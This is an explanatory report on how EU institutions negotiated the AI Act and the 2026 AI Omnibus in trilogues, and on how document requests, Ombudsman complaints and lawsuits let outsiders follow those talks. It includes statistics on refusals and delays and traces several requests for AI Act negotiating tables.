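# Document requests, court cases and lobbying registers as checks on how AI safety rules are negotiated

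## How AI rules are negotiated and what an outsider would need to see

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets safety duties for "high-risk" systems such as those in medical devices or toys, and places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A second law, the AI Omnibus, amended it in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties among other changes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed both laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, then had to agree on the same text.

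Negotiators did most of their work on AI safety rules behind closed doors. Outsiders who want to know what they traded, and at whose request, can use their legal right to request documents, sue when an institution refuses, and search public lobbying registers. These tools mostly reveal what somebody has already written down, so it matters a great deal who takes part at each stage and what record they keep.

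### From the proposal to the two mandates

Commission officials draft a proposal, the commissioners adopt it, and the Commission publishes it. That text is the baseline for judging later changes. The debate behind it is harder to see, because the published minutes of commissioners' meetings list decisions but not who disagreed.

The proposal then passes through up to three levels in the Council, according to the European Parliament's handbook on the procedure (2020). National officials review the text in a working party. Whatever they cannot settle goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers if necessary. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, which was Cyprus in the first half of 2026, steers the work. Only ministers formally vote. At the lower levels, the presidency sounds out governments until it thinks it has a majority.

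The working party for the AI Omnibus was the Antici Group (Simplification). One of its documents, the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), collects written remarks from 21 named governments on a single draft. It shows that Spain had proposed a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Ireland supported the idea. Belgium liked the aim but did not want it to delay the law, and Finland opposed adding any prohibitions because of the delay.

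A day later the presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) to explain the changes in the next draft. Some entries give reasons. For example, the presidency renamed a category from "Agentic AI" to "Emerging AI technologies" to keep it more open. Others only restate the change. The entry on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments for AI developers, gives a new deadline of 2 December 2027 without explaining it. Both papers are marked LIMITE, meaning internal use only, but are now on the Council's document server. Coreper agreed the Council's mandate, its opening position for the talks with Parliament, on 13 March 2026.

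Parliament works in parallel, through committees. Two of them shared the Omnibus, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties. Each file has a rapporteur, the member who steers it and later leads the negotiations. According to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the two rapporteurs for the Omnibus were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file. Committees normally meet in public and their votes are on record, but rapporteurs and shadows strike their deals in separate closed meetings. The Parliament has maintained that nobody has to take minutes at these meetings.

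The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). The first trilogue took place the same day.

### The trilogue

A trilogue is a closed meeting in which negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which began as an informal practice in the 1990s. The institutions held 973 of them during the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, according to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025). In that term, 86% of proposals passed at first reading, the earliest stage at which the Parliament and the Council can agree.

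The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, with a committee chair or vice-chair presiding and any shadow rapporteurs who wish to attend. Representatives of the country holding the presidency lead the talks for the Council, according to the Council's page on the procedure. The other governments hear about the talks afterwards in Coreper or the working party. The Commission is officially a mediator, but Del Monte cites an expert who found that it often behaves more like a committed negotiator defending its own draft.

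Much of what is known about what happens in these meetings comes from the legal scholar Päivi Leino-Sandberg, who drew on 63 interviews from 2015 to 2020 with people in the three institutions, national administrations, the European Central Bank and the European Ombudsman's office. Her interviewees said that there are no joint minutes and that each institution reports back to its own side in its own way. Civil servants and political advisers settle most points beforehand in technical meetings, and sometimes the politicians only confirm the result. The line between "technical" and "political" is unclear, and several people told her that important matters can stay on the technical side, where no elected politician visibly answers for them.

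These anonymous recollections are good evidence of how the work runs, but weaker evidence of how often it runs that way. The AI Omnibus negotiations match them closely, though. In April 2026 the publisher Table.Briefings obtained an internal note to the ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). According to the note, the first trilogue gave the technical level a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal. After three weeks of technical meetings, the presidency had agreed most of it with Parliament, leaving five topics for the politicians at the second trilogue on 28 April.

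That meeting ran for 12 hours and ended without a deal (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May after another nine hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026).

### The four-column document

Without joint minutes, the one record that all three institutions draw up together is the working table of the trilogue. Its first three columns hold the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and the fourth holds the compromise so far. Each provision gets its own numbered row. Here is an invented one, about a duty to report accidents:

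| Commission proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers shall report a serious incident within 30 days. | Providers shall report a serious incident within 3 days. | Providers shall report a serious incident within 30 days of confirming that their system caused it. | Providers shall report a serious incident within 10 days of confirming that their system caused it. |

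The first column contains the Commission's proposal, a 30-day deadline. Parliament finds this too slow and puts 3 days in the second. In the third, the governments keep the 30 days but count them only from when the company has confirmed that its own system was to blame. These three columns don't change during the talks. The fourth starts empty, and staff fill it in and revise it as the negotiators exchange offers.

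Parliament seems to have done well on the number of days. But the Council's condition survived, and it may well matter more, since a company that takes six months to confirm the cause now has six months and ten days. An outsider could see that from this row, but not which government wanted the condition, whether a company had suggested it, or whether Parliament accepted it in return for a concession forty rows further down.

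Real tables also colour-code the rows. Green rows are provisionally agreed, yellow rows still need work on the wording, and red rows need a political decision. Negotiators can reopen any row, including a green one, until they have settled the whole text. When the Parliament released a batch of tables in answer to De Capitani's *Agendas and legislative preparatory documents* (2025), a request for trilogue papers, it warned that nobody should treat the fourth column as agreed.

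For example, row 171 of the AI Omnibus table sets the date by which generative AI systems already on the market must make their output detectable as artificial. The Commission and the Council proposed 2 February 2027, Parliament proposed 2 November 2026, and on 17 April the fourth column was still blank. The final date, 2 December 2026, appears in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its work on AI. The timeline describes this as a cut in the grace period from six months to three, but the period is four months counting from 2 August 2026, the cut-off date in the row. The error is small, but someone relying on the official summary would conclude that Parliament got the date it asked for, when it conceded a month.

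Many people see these tables during the talks. The Austrian Parliament received the 26 March version the next day, according to its file *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, consulted the 15 April version and reported on it in *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*. The general public mostly gets the opening positions, the outcome and whatever the rapporteur tells the committee in between, according to *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that wants the tables published.

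Someone without such contacts can ask for the table and contest a refusal. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and can inspect withheld documents, but it cannot order their release. The EU's General Court is the first court to hear lawsuits against refusals of access.

### After the deal

A trilogue deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council vote on it. Outsiders can in principle object before then, but they have little chance of getting the deal reopened. An ambassador who had spent three years on Coreper told Leino-Sandberg about only one reopened deal, on car emissions, and a parliamentary assistant who had been through more than thirty trilogues had never seen a deal reopened.

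Those interviews ended in 2020, and governments have since become somewhat less reliable. ClientEarth lists three cases from 2023 and 2024 in which member states resisted finished deals on combustion engines, companies' duties to police their supply chains, and nature restoration. The supply-chain law ended up covering far fewer companies. Deals can therefore be reopened, but in these examples the governments that did so had been represented in the talks throughout.

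This did not happen to the AI Omnibus. Coreper approved the deal on 13 May, and Parliament's two committees followed on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). After the plenary vote, Council staff advised the ambassadors that the result matched the compromise and should therefore be acceptable. Their note, the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), recommends putting the law on the ministers' agenda as an "A" item, which ministers normally approve without debate.

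The dates below are the basis for judging how late a document arrives. The Omnibus dates come from the Council's timeline and Niestadt (2026), *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those for the last three steps come from two law firms' notices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Step | AI Act | AI Omnibus |
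|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council mandate | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Political deal | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's final vote | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
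| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The period between Parliament's position and the political deal matters most for outside scrutiny, because trilogue documents exist then and the text can still change. This period lasted almost six months for the AI Act and six weeks for the Omnibus, and the technical meetings had settled most of the Omnibus text after about three weeks.

### Three questions

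Verifying how a rule came about means answering three questions. What changed, and when? Who asked for it? Why did the negotiators accept it?

In the biggest fight over the Omnibus, Parliament wanted to move an entire list of product laws, covering machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and more, from one section of an annex to another. According to the presidency's account in the leaked note, this seemingly administrative change would have largely exempted AI in those products from the AI Act's high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and no government supported it. The presidency then asked the governments which of four fallback options they could accept. The most generous would have moved only some of the laws, with the Machinery Regulation given as an example.

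The adopted law amends the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission's proposal would have left unchanged. The Council's summary of the softer arrangement for other products mentions medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, but not machinery. This suggests that the negotiators agreed on something close to the most generous option. The first question therefore has a decent answer, accurate to within the three weeks between the note and the deal.

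The table attributes the change only to "Parliament", which has more than 700 members. It does not show which members first wanted the change, or which companies or trade associations, if any, had asked them for it. To find out, an outsider would need the drafting history inside Parliament and a record of who met whom.

The third question is the hardest to answer because the note shows what the presidency was ready to consider giving, but not what Parliament gave in return on 7 May. There may be no document that does. A Parliament official told Leino-Sandberg that "exhaustion is often the real motivation for closing a file", a motive that negotiators do not record in the fourth column.

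## How a request for EU documents works and how long it takes

If the negotiators wrote something down, an outsider can ask the EU institution that holds the record for it by filing an access-to-documents request. The rules are in Regulation 1049/2001, which the EU has not revised since adopting it in 2001. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, may file a request without giving a reason. The institutions can also accept requests from elsewhere. About 7% of the people who sent requests to the Council in 2025 were in the UK or another country outside the EU, according to the draft of the Council of the EU's *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026).

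The regulation defines a document by its content, so an email or text message about official business counts as much as a signed letter. The strictest standard of openness applies to "legislative documents", which are papers that an institution draws up or receives while making an EU law. These include letters from companies that want to change a bill. Since a 2018 court ruling, they also include papers the Commission prepares before proposing a law.

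### Two rounds inside the institution

A request has to describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which is hard for someone who does not know what exists. The Council made this somewhat easier in January 2025, when its public register began listing working papers, such as governments' written comments on a draft, straight away. Before that, their titles came out in lists, usually twice a year.

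At the European Commission, the department that handles a subject answers initial requests about it. For AI, this is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. It received about 360 of the Commission's 6,434 initial requests in 2025 (5.6%), according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026).

The institution has 15 working days to reply. It can extend the deadline once, by another 15, in "exceptional cases", but the Council did so for 37% of initial requests in 2025. For example, the Council of the EU (2026) registered a request on 16 March for minutes of its Africa working party, extended the deadline on 9 April and replied on 30 April, 15 working days later. The Commission can miss even an extended deadline. On AskTheEU (2025), a website where people file requests in public, it moved its deadline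 for papers on CO2 emission rules from 20 November to 11 December and then missed the new date.

The Commission starts counting its response time only once it considers a request clear. It sometimes takes a while to ask for clarification, and that wait never counts as delay.

Someone who gets a full or partial refusal has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks the institution to review its own decision. The institution then has the same time limits as for the initial request. At the Commission, a central unit reviews the decision. At the Council, the application goes through a working party and then the ambassadors in Coreper before the Council adopts the reply. The member governments therefore decide whether to uphold a refusal to release their own negotiating papers.

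Under the regulation, a requester who gets no answer by the first deadline can treat this as a refusal and file the confirmatory application. If the second deadline also passes without an answer, the requester can complain or sue. In practice, however, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the time the European Commission takes to deal with requests*, published in March 2023, found that the Commission sometimes kept working on the overdue first reply after receiving a confirmatory application. When it had sent that reply, it cancelled the application and told the requester to file a new one. The Commission said this preserves the right to two full rounds, but it also makes a requester who has already waited too long start the second round again.

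### The Ombudsman or the General Court

After the second round, there are two ways to continue. One is a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which is free and open to anyone within two years, provided they have first tried to resolve the matter with the institution. The Ombudsman's staff can inspect even classified papers, and in January 2026 they read one on the Council's premises with Council officials present. The Ombudsman can then propose a solution, recommend release or find maladministration, but none of these binds the institution.

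Pressure from the Ombudsman is sometimes enough to get documents released. The Council had refused to release three papers on Spain's request to make Catalan, Basque and Galician official EU languages. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in November 2025, and the Council released all three in January. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* reports that requesters also eventually got access in two older cases, about negotiations on the EU's laws for large online platforms, but too late for the documents to inform the public debate.

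The European Ombudsman's inquiries into refused or delayed access took 104 working days on average in 2025, or about five months, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* (2026). Under a fast-track procedure, the Ombudsman aims to open an inquiry within five working days of registering the complaint.

The General Court can annul a refusal, but a requester has only about two months to sue, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend that deadline. The Ombudsman also cannot investigate a matter that is before a court. Anyone who waits for the outcome of an average inquiry will therefore miss the chance to sue over that refusal. Few people sue, and the General Court received only 18 new cases about access to Commission documents in 2025.

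An institution can meet all these time limits and still give its final answer only after a fast negotiation has ended. If someone had requested a paper on 26 March 2026, the day Parliament adopted its position on the AI Omnibus, the basic deadline would have fallen around 21 April, allowing for public holidays. That was a week before the second trilogue. With an extension, the deadline would have fallen around 13 May, six days after the deal. If the institution had refused that day, the requester had immediately made a confirmatory application, and the institution had taken the full 30 working days to answer it, the final answer would have come at the end of June, as ministers cast the last vote.

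### What an institution may withhold

An institution can refuse access to all or part of a document only on grounds listed in the regulation, called exceptions. The table shows the five exceptions that matter most for legislation.

| Exception | Example from a legislative file | Can a public interest in disclosure override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing decision-making | Governments' comments on a draft | Yes |
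| Legal advice | The Council Legal Service's opinion on a proposal | Yes |
| Commercial interests | Trade secrets in a company's submission | Yes |
| International relations | A note on talks with a foreign government about the bill | No |
| Personal data | Names of junior officials in an email | No, but a requester can obtain the data by showing a specific need in the public interest |

Public security, defence and the EU's or a member state's financial, monetary or economic policy work like international relations, with no override.

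For the first three rows, the institution has to decide whether release would cause real harm and, if so, whether the public interest in seeing the document is strong enough to release it anyway. Suppose an AI company's submission describes a confidential test method, and the results show a danger that the bill is meant to address. Officials could accept that release would hurt the company and still decide to publish. If the same results came from a foreign government and release would damage relations with it, officials could not count the danger as a reason to publish.

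In every row the harm must be specific and reasonably foreseeable, and for legislative documents the courts read the exceptions "all the more strictly". If only part of a document is sensitive, the institution must release the rest. Sometimes it can instead rely on a general presumption of non-disclosure, which lets it refuse a whole class of documents without examining each one. The Ombudsman has found that the Commission uses these presumptions too freely, for example when it refused to release the assessment of its own risks that the social network X made under EU law.

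When a document came from a third party, such as a company or a government, the institution usually asks whether they object to its release. In the files that the European Ombudsman inspected for the 2023 recommendation, Commission departments normally followed the third party's view in the first round. In the second round, the Commission overruled objections in only two of almost 70 files. A lobbyist who asked for a change in the law therefore usually gets a say in whether the public can see what they asked for.

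### How the Council and the Commission handled requests on three laws

The best evidence on how these rules work for legislation comes from an inquiry (OI/4/2023/MIK) that Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened in October 2023. It covered three recent laws that had attracted a lot of public interest: the Digital Markets Act (which regulates the largest online platforms), the revised Emissions Trading Directive and the Minimum Wage Directive. Parliament had received only five requests on these laws, too few to judge. The Ombudsman's decision of December 2024 contains the results for the Council of the European Union and the Commission.

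The Council had received 101 initial requests and three confirmatory applications. It released 325 documents in full and 47 in part, and refused 46. O'Reilly asked to see every initial reply in which the Council had withheld something, plus 15 in which it had not. Her staff inspected 47 replies in total, so the Council had withheld something in 32. It invoked the exception for ongoing decision-making in 32 cases, so it seems to have used this exception every time. It invoked the exception for legal advice in 14 cases.

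O'Reilly's staff read all 58 of the Commission's initial replies and all five of its confirmatory decisions. Most gave partial access. In 15 cases, the Commission cited the protection of ongoing decision-making to withhold internal drafts and records of its exchanges with lobbyists and governments. It cited the protection of legal advice in three.

O'Reilly mainly criticised the reasons the institutions gave for withholding documents. The Council argued that its papers were preliminary, that the subject was complex and controversial, and that disclosure would put its staff under pressure and make a deal less likely. The Commission argued that it needed "space to think" and that the public would misinterpret early drafts. In some replies its only reason was that the procedure was still going on. The EU courts had already rejected these arguments, which would justify withholding almost everything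 because nearly any bill is controversial and nearly any draft is preliminary. None of the inspected replies explicitly acknowledged that the papers were legislative documents. On the public interest in disclosure, the institutions wrote only that they had not identified an overriding one.

Governments may well compromise less easily if every provisional position becomes public, but the law requires the institution to show this for the document in question. In most of the inspected refusals on this ground, neither institution had tried to do so.

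The Commission's use of commercial interests as a reason to withhold documents is probably the most relevant finding for AI rules, since it concerned large technology companies lobbying on a technology law. In some cases the Commission blacked out a few passages that did look like business secrets. In others it withheld entire documents in which companies gave their opinions on the draft Digital Markets Act and proposed amendments. O'Reilly could see no business strategy or know-how in them that deserved protection. The Commission justified some refusals by saying that the papers contained the companies' "views" and "positions", which are what an outsider would want to see.

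O'Reilly suggested that the institutions tell lobbyists in advance that their submissions are in principle public, and ask them to mark any real secrets when they submit. This would also save time, because officials would less often need to consult the lobbyists later.

The Council was much faster than the Commission, meeting the 15-day limit on average. The Commission's late initial replies break down as follows, with the total time calculated from the 30-day maximum.

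| Delay beyond the extended deadline | Replies | Total time from request to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 working days | 9 | 6 to 9 weeks |
| 15 to 30 working days | 7 | 9 to 12 weeks |
| 30 to 45 working days | 8 | 12 to 15 weeks |
| About 60, 90 and 120 working days | 3 | About 18, 24 and 30 weeks |

These add up to 27 late replies out of 58, or 47%. The decision puts the share at "more than half" in one paragraph and at around half in a later one. Around half is correct for initial replies. "More than half" is correct only if all five confirmatory decisions were also late, for a total of 32 out of 63. O'Reilly doesn't give a count for those, and says only that the delays were "equally significant".

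Of the 58 requesters, 11 waited twelve weeks or more, longer than the period between Parliament's position on the AI Omnibus and the political deal. The sample covers only three prominent laws, and requests about them may have been harder than usual.

### Delay across the Commission

O'Reilly had already studied the Commission's delays across all subjects, using data for 2021. That year the Commission received 8,420 initial requests and took 20 working days on average to deal with them. About 16% of its decisions came after the 30-day maximum. The 355 confirmatory applications took much longer, at 93 working days on average. Of these, 85% were late, more than 60% took over 60 working days, and the slowest took 291.

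If the confirmatory application in the imaginary AI Omnibus example had gone to the Commission and taken the 2021 average time, the answer would have arrived in late September, two months after the law entered into force.

Requesters contested fewer than 10% of the negative decisions, so most never reached the slow stage. But those who do contest a refusal tend to want sensitive documents. One journalist waited nearly two years to get documents about 1.5 million medical masks that the Commission had bought early in the Covid-19 pandemic and that turned out to be substandard.

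The Commission blamed the delays on the number and size of the requests, the need to consult others, translation, and a shortage of staff. The files only partly supported this. Third parties normally replied within five working days, the Legal Service almost always replied within two weeks, and few cases needed translation. Consultations coincided with long delays generally because the Commission had started them late, often after the 30 days had run out. The staffing argument is more plausible, since the team that handles confirmatory applications had not grown in line with its work. O'Reilly still called the delays "more of a cultural problem" in Agence Europe's *European Commission needs to overhaul its access to documents policy*, because they tended to affect major public issues.

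The European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission fix its delays in handling document requests as a priority. Her office's case page, *The time taken by the European Commission to deal with requests*, records that she sent Parliament a special report on the matter in September 2023. A special report is the Ombudsman's last resort. Parliament backed her unanimously in March 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*.

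It is hard to tell whether replies have become faster since, because the main text of the Commission's report on 2025 contains no reply times. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2024 of Regulation (EC)* (2025) records 641 confirmatory applications and 514 replies in 2024, so the backlog probably grew by more than a hundred. According to the report on 2025, the Commission received 697 that year and sent 681 replies, so it was roughly keeping up but not reducing the backlog. Delay remains the most common complaint, accounting for 70% of the Ombudsman's inquiries into how the Commission handles access requests.

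### The institutions' defence

The institutions can point out that they release most of what people ask for. The figures below are for 2025, except for Parliament's, which are for 2024, and the Commission's reply times, which are for 2021. Parliament's figures come from its resolution *Public access to documents* (2026), which covers how all three institutions apply the regulation.

| | Parliament | Council | Commission |
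|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a first reply, in working days | 9 | 17 | 20 |
| Average time for a confirmatory reply, in working days | Not given | 30 | 93 |
| Full access in the first round | 91% positive replies, full and partial not separated | 74% of documents | 28.5% of documents |
| Partial access | (see above) | 12% | 48.7% |
| Refused | (see above) | 14% | 22.8% |

The Commission's low share of full releases makes it look more secretive than it is. Personal data accounted for 55% of the exceptions it applied in the first round, and in O'Reilly's sample this mostly meant removing the names of Commission staff, which nobody had requested. Commercial interests came next at 14%. Ongoing decision-making made up only 5.5%, but that figure covers requests on every subject, most of which have nothing to do with a bill under negotiation.

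The Council reports that 88% of the legislative documents it added to its register in 2025 are now fully public. But only 1,953 of those 21,336 documents (9%) were public when they first circulated. The Council made the others public later, and many of the working papers dated from earlier years. The 88% figure is therefore a poor measure of what someone could have read while a law was still under negotiation.

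The number of initial requests to the Commission has fallen every year since 2021, by 24% in total, while confirmatory applications, the stage with the long delays, have nearly doubled. A Commission spokesperson told The Brussels Times in April 2026 that the Commission applies the highest standards of any public institution in the world and faces "a colossal number of requests". Each request may also cover more documents than before, as the Commission maintains. Workload is therefore a fair explanation for some of the delay, but the Commission has had several years to move staff from initial requests to confirmatory applications.

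Professional lobbyists file some of the requests the Council handles. The Council received a record 3,881 initial requests in 2025, and eight people at a single public affairs consultancy sent 842 of them. A consultancy that files requests all year learns which papers exist and how to ask for them, which gives it an advantage over a citizen with one question.

The Commission also reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration in only eight of the 104 access cases against it that she closed in 2025. But a case can end without such a finding because the institution gives in and releases the documents, as the Council did over the Spanish languages.

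Contesting a refusal seems worthwhile. In 2025 the Commission's reviewers released at least some additional material from about two thirds of the documents they re-examined. Parliament sees similar results from earlier years as a sign that departments do not assess initial requests thoroughly. Another explanation is that people mostly contest the refusals that look weakest.

### Whether to rewrite the 2001 law

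Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 602 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for “ambitious” revision of rules on access to documents* (2026). It points to a basic weakness in the regulation, the lack of any penalty for an institution that misses a deadline. The requester's only remedies are a non-binding recommendation or a slow and expensive lawsuit. Parliament wants a new law with sanctions and narrower exceptions.

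According to the resolution, which covers 2022 to 2024, the Commission missed the legal time limits in 85% of "reviewed cases", and in 60% the delay was more than 60 working days. This is misleading, because the figures appear to be O'Reilly's for 2021 and to cover only confirmatory applications, not requests in general. Her 60% was also the share of cases that took more than 60 working days in total, not the share that were late by that much.

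Teresa Anjinho, who succeeded O'Reilly in February 2025, has become firmer on reform. That April she wanted it to be "discussed seriously" (Agence Europe's *Teresa Anjinho open to reform of rules on access to documents*). By June 2026 she was arguing in *Transparency as a fundamental right* (Anjinho, 2026) that it was time to revise the regulation. On 2 October she made the case for revision to a Council working party, saying that the rules are unclear, the institutions apply the exceptions too broadly, and replies take too long. She added that the Council had accepted all of her office's suggestions in its 2025 follow-up, but she expects complaints about restricted papers and trilogues to continue.

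The main argument against reform is that it could backfire. The Council and the Commission would help to write the new law, and both have spent years defending a broad reading of the exceptions. Many of the strict tests that requesters now rely on come from court rulings on the current wording, and a new text could weaken them. In April 2026, Anjinho herself acknowledged a risk of "regression". Her answer to journalists, in *How the EU’s transparency law works in practice*, is that the system already does not work as intended. Requesters need to know court judgments, Ombudsman decisions and internal guidelines just to argue their case.

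She is right that the current law works badly, but that does not show that a new one would be better. Most of the failures described here, including the missed deadlines and generic reasons, breach the existing rules, so clearer wording alone would probably not change much. Penalties for lateness might, but they are the change the institutions have the most reason to resist.

Reform is not close. The Commission proposed changes in 2008 and 2011, but negotiations stalled, and it withdrew both proposals in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Only the Commission can propose a replacement, which would most likely be negotiated in trilogues.

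## What document requests on the AI Act produced, and when

Several people requested papers on the AI Act and the AI Omnibus. Most of the correspondence is on AskTheEU, so anyone can compare what they received with the negotiating calendar. The institutions eventually released most of the papers, but usually after the negotiators had moved on to a later text. They released the tables for the last two AI Omnibus trilogues only after the final vote.

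### The trade department's papers

In April 2023, a man representing a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission for everything its trade department had sent or received about the AI Act since April 2021. The department, which was not in charge of the law, had commented on the parts that affected trade. He wanted to know whether the EU put its trade negotiations ahead of its own lawmaking.

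When the Commission did not reply, the applicant filed a confirmatory application in June. He got no reply to that either and complained to the European Ombudsman in August. After her office intervened, the Commission sent its first answer on 28 August, though it had been due by late May. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission had found 14 documents. It released three in full and seven with personal data removed, and withheld two entirely and parts of two more. It also closed his confirmatory application, a practice the Ombudsman had criticised that March.

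He had ten of the 14 documents five weeks before the third AI Act trilogue, when the text could still change. The Commission withheld the other four, citing international relations. It was negotiating rules on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization and on digital trade with individual countries, and it argued that releasing the papers would help the other side. It said it could not explain further without revealing their contents.

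The man replied that the public should know if trade talks were weakening the protection of people in the EU. His argument was reasonable but could not succeed, because the exception for international relations has no public-interest override. He could only argue that releasing the documents would not harm those relations, and he had to do so without having seen them.

He caused part of the delay himself by waiting more than five months after the Commission's answer to complain again, on 13 February 2024. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry six days later, according to her case page, *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024). Commission officials told her staff at a meeting that they would now release more, since the EU had adopted the AI Act and some of the trade talks had ended. The Commission did so in September 2024, about 17 months after the request and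 a month after the law entered into force.

The Ombudsman found no manifest error in the Commission's decision to keep withholding some material, and the complainant was satisfied overall. The harm to the trade talks may well have been real. But the Commission released the papers partly because the AI Act was finished, so they came too late to affect it.

### Asking Parliament for the AI Act table

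The first four AI Act trilogues took place on 14 June, 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October 2023. These dates come from the Council of the European Union's note on the final compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which the Danish Parliament has published. The last trilogue began on 6 December and led to the deal of 9 December.

Two early requests involved confusion about which law they concerned. In one, Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, a German campaign group, asked in October 2022 for the AI Act's current table with the results of the latest trilogue. The title of his request, *4CT 2022/0303(COD) Ai Act* (Duffy, 2022), contains the procedure number of the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on compensation for harm involving AI. He noticed that he had mixed something up and withdrew the request. No such table existed yet, because the AI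 Act trilogues were still eight months away.

In June 2023, Schmalenberger (2023), in *Three column AI Act*, asked Parliament for the trilogue text of the AI Act. Parliament confused the Act with the AI Liability Directive, though his request had not cited a wrong number. It replied that the directive had not reached trilogues yet and closed the file. When he wrote back with the right number, Parliament registered a new request on 28 June, six days after the first, with a new 15-day deadline. It then directed him to a table that was already on a committee's website, in a folder called "MANDATE".

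Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, got the same kind of answer. His request, *Trilogue AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), asked for the latest four-column document and the draft agenda. Parliament registered the request on 19 July, the day after the second trilogue. Parliament referred him to a table from 23 June, also in the "MANDATE" folder, but did not tell him where to find the agenda.

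That table was 26 days old and probably had little or nothing in the fourth column. It was dated only nine days after the first trilogue, its folder was named after the opening positions, and Schmalenberger had described the document he wanted as having three columns "at this stage". If so, it put three public texts side by side, which helps readers compare them but doesn't show what the negotiators had offered each other.

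### De Capitani's standing requests

Every few weeks or months, Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, requests the agendas and tables of all trilogues held since his previous request. He has also sued the institutions over such papers. Between March 2023 and June 2026, he filed 27 of these requests with Parliament, and he sends parallel ones to the Council.

De Capitani's request of 6 July 2023, *Agendas and EU legislative preparatory documents debated in Trilogues meetings* (2023), covered the first AI Act trilogue. For the AI Act, Parliament released an agenda but no table, although it released tables for the other laws the request covered. The most likely explanation is that no table was ready, because the negotiators met immediately after Parliament's vote.

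De Capitani obtained more documents on the autumn negotiations. On 13 November he filed a request, *Meeting agendas and legislative preparatory documents debated in Trilogues* (De Capitani, 2023), and Parliament eventually released the agenda and the table for the October trilogue, which it dates to 23 October rather than the 24th. But on 4 December, two days before the last trilogue, Parliament was still extending its deadline for replying, so the table was six weeks old even if it replied the next day.

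The next request, *Meeting agendas and legislative preparatory documents* (De Capitani, 2023), covered the table for the last trilogue. De Capitani filed it on 19 December, ten days after the deal. In January 2024 Parliament extended the deadline for this request too, saying that it covered 191 documents on 69 laws, many longer than 300 pages, and that Parliament was still consulting the other institutions. Meanwhile, the Austrian law firm Schönherr had a copy of the full text, which it labelled *AI-Act Draft* (Schönherr, 2024), status 21 January.

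Both autumn tables came with Parliament's usual warning about the fourth column, which suggests that the column contained text. If so, these tables were much more informative than the one from June. The second probably came out before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, so a reader could have compared the late drafts with the deal, but it was too late to ask negotiators to change the text.

### The AI Omnibus tables

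The Omnibus was negotiated too quickly for this method. De Capitani's 25th request covered trilogues up to 21 March 2026, five days before the first one on the Omnibus. His 27th, De Capitani (2026), covered 24 April to 9 June. Parliament registered it on 15 June, the day before its final vote on the Omnibus, and extended the deadline on 6 July. The reply, sent later, lists Omnibus documents for 28 April and 6 May, the dates of the second and third trilogues.

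Parliament released the tables, but at least two months after the deal and a week after ministers cast the last vote. De Capitani's 26th request must have covered the first trilogue, on 26 March. If he filed it at the end of the period it covered, as he usually does, even an on-time reply would have come around 20 May, about two weeks after the deal. AskTheEU marks the Council's reply to his parallel June request as delayed.

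Some of this delay comes from the way he asks. He waits for a period to end and then requests dozens of documents, so the earliest meetings are already weeks or months in the past. The replies then take four to six weeks:

| Trilogues covered | Registered | Answered | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March to 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 39 |
| 9 October 2025 to 8 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 42 |
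| 9 January to 20 February 2026 | 23 February 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 45 |
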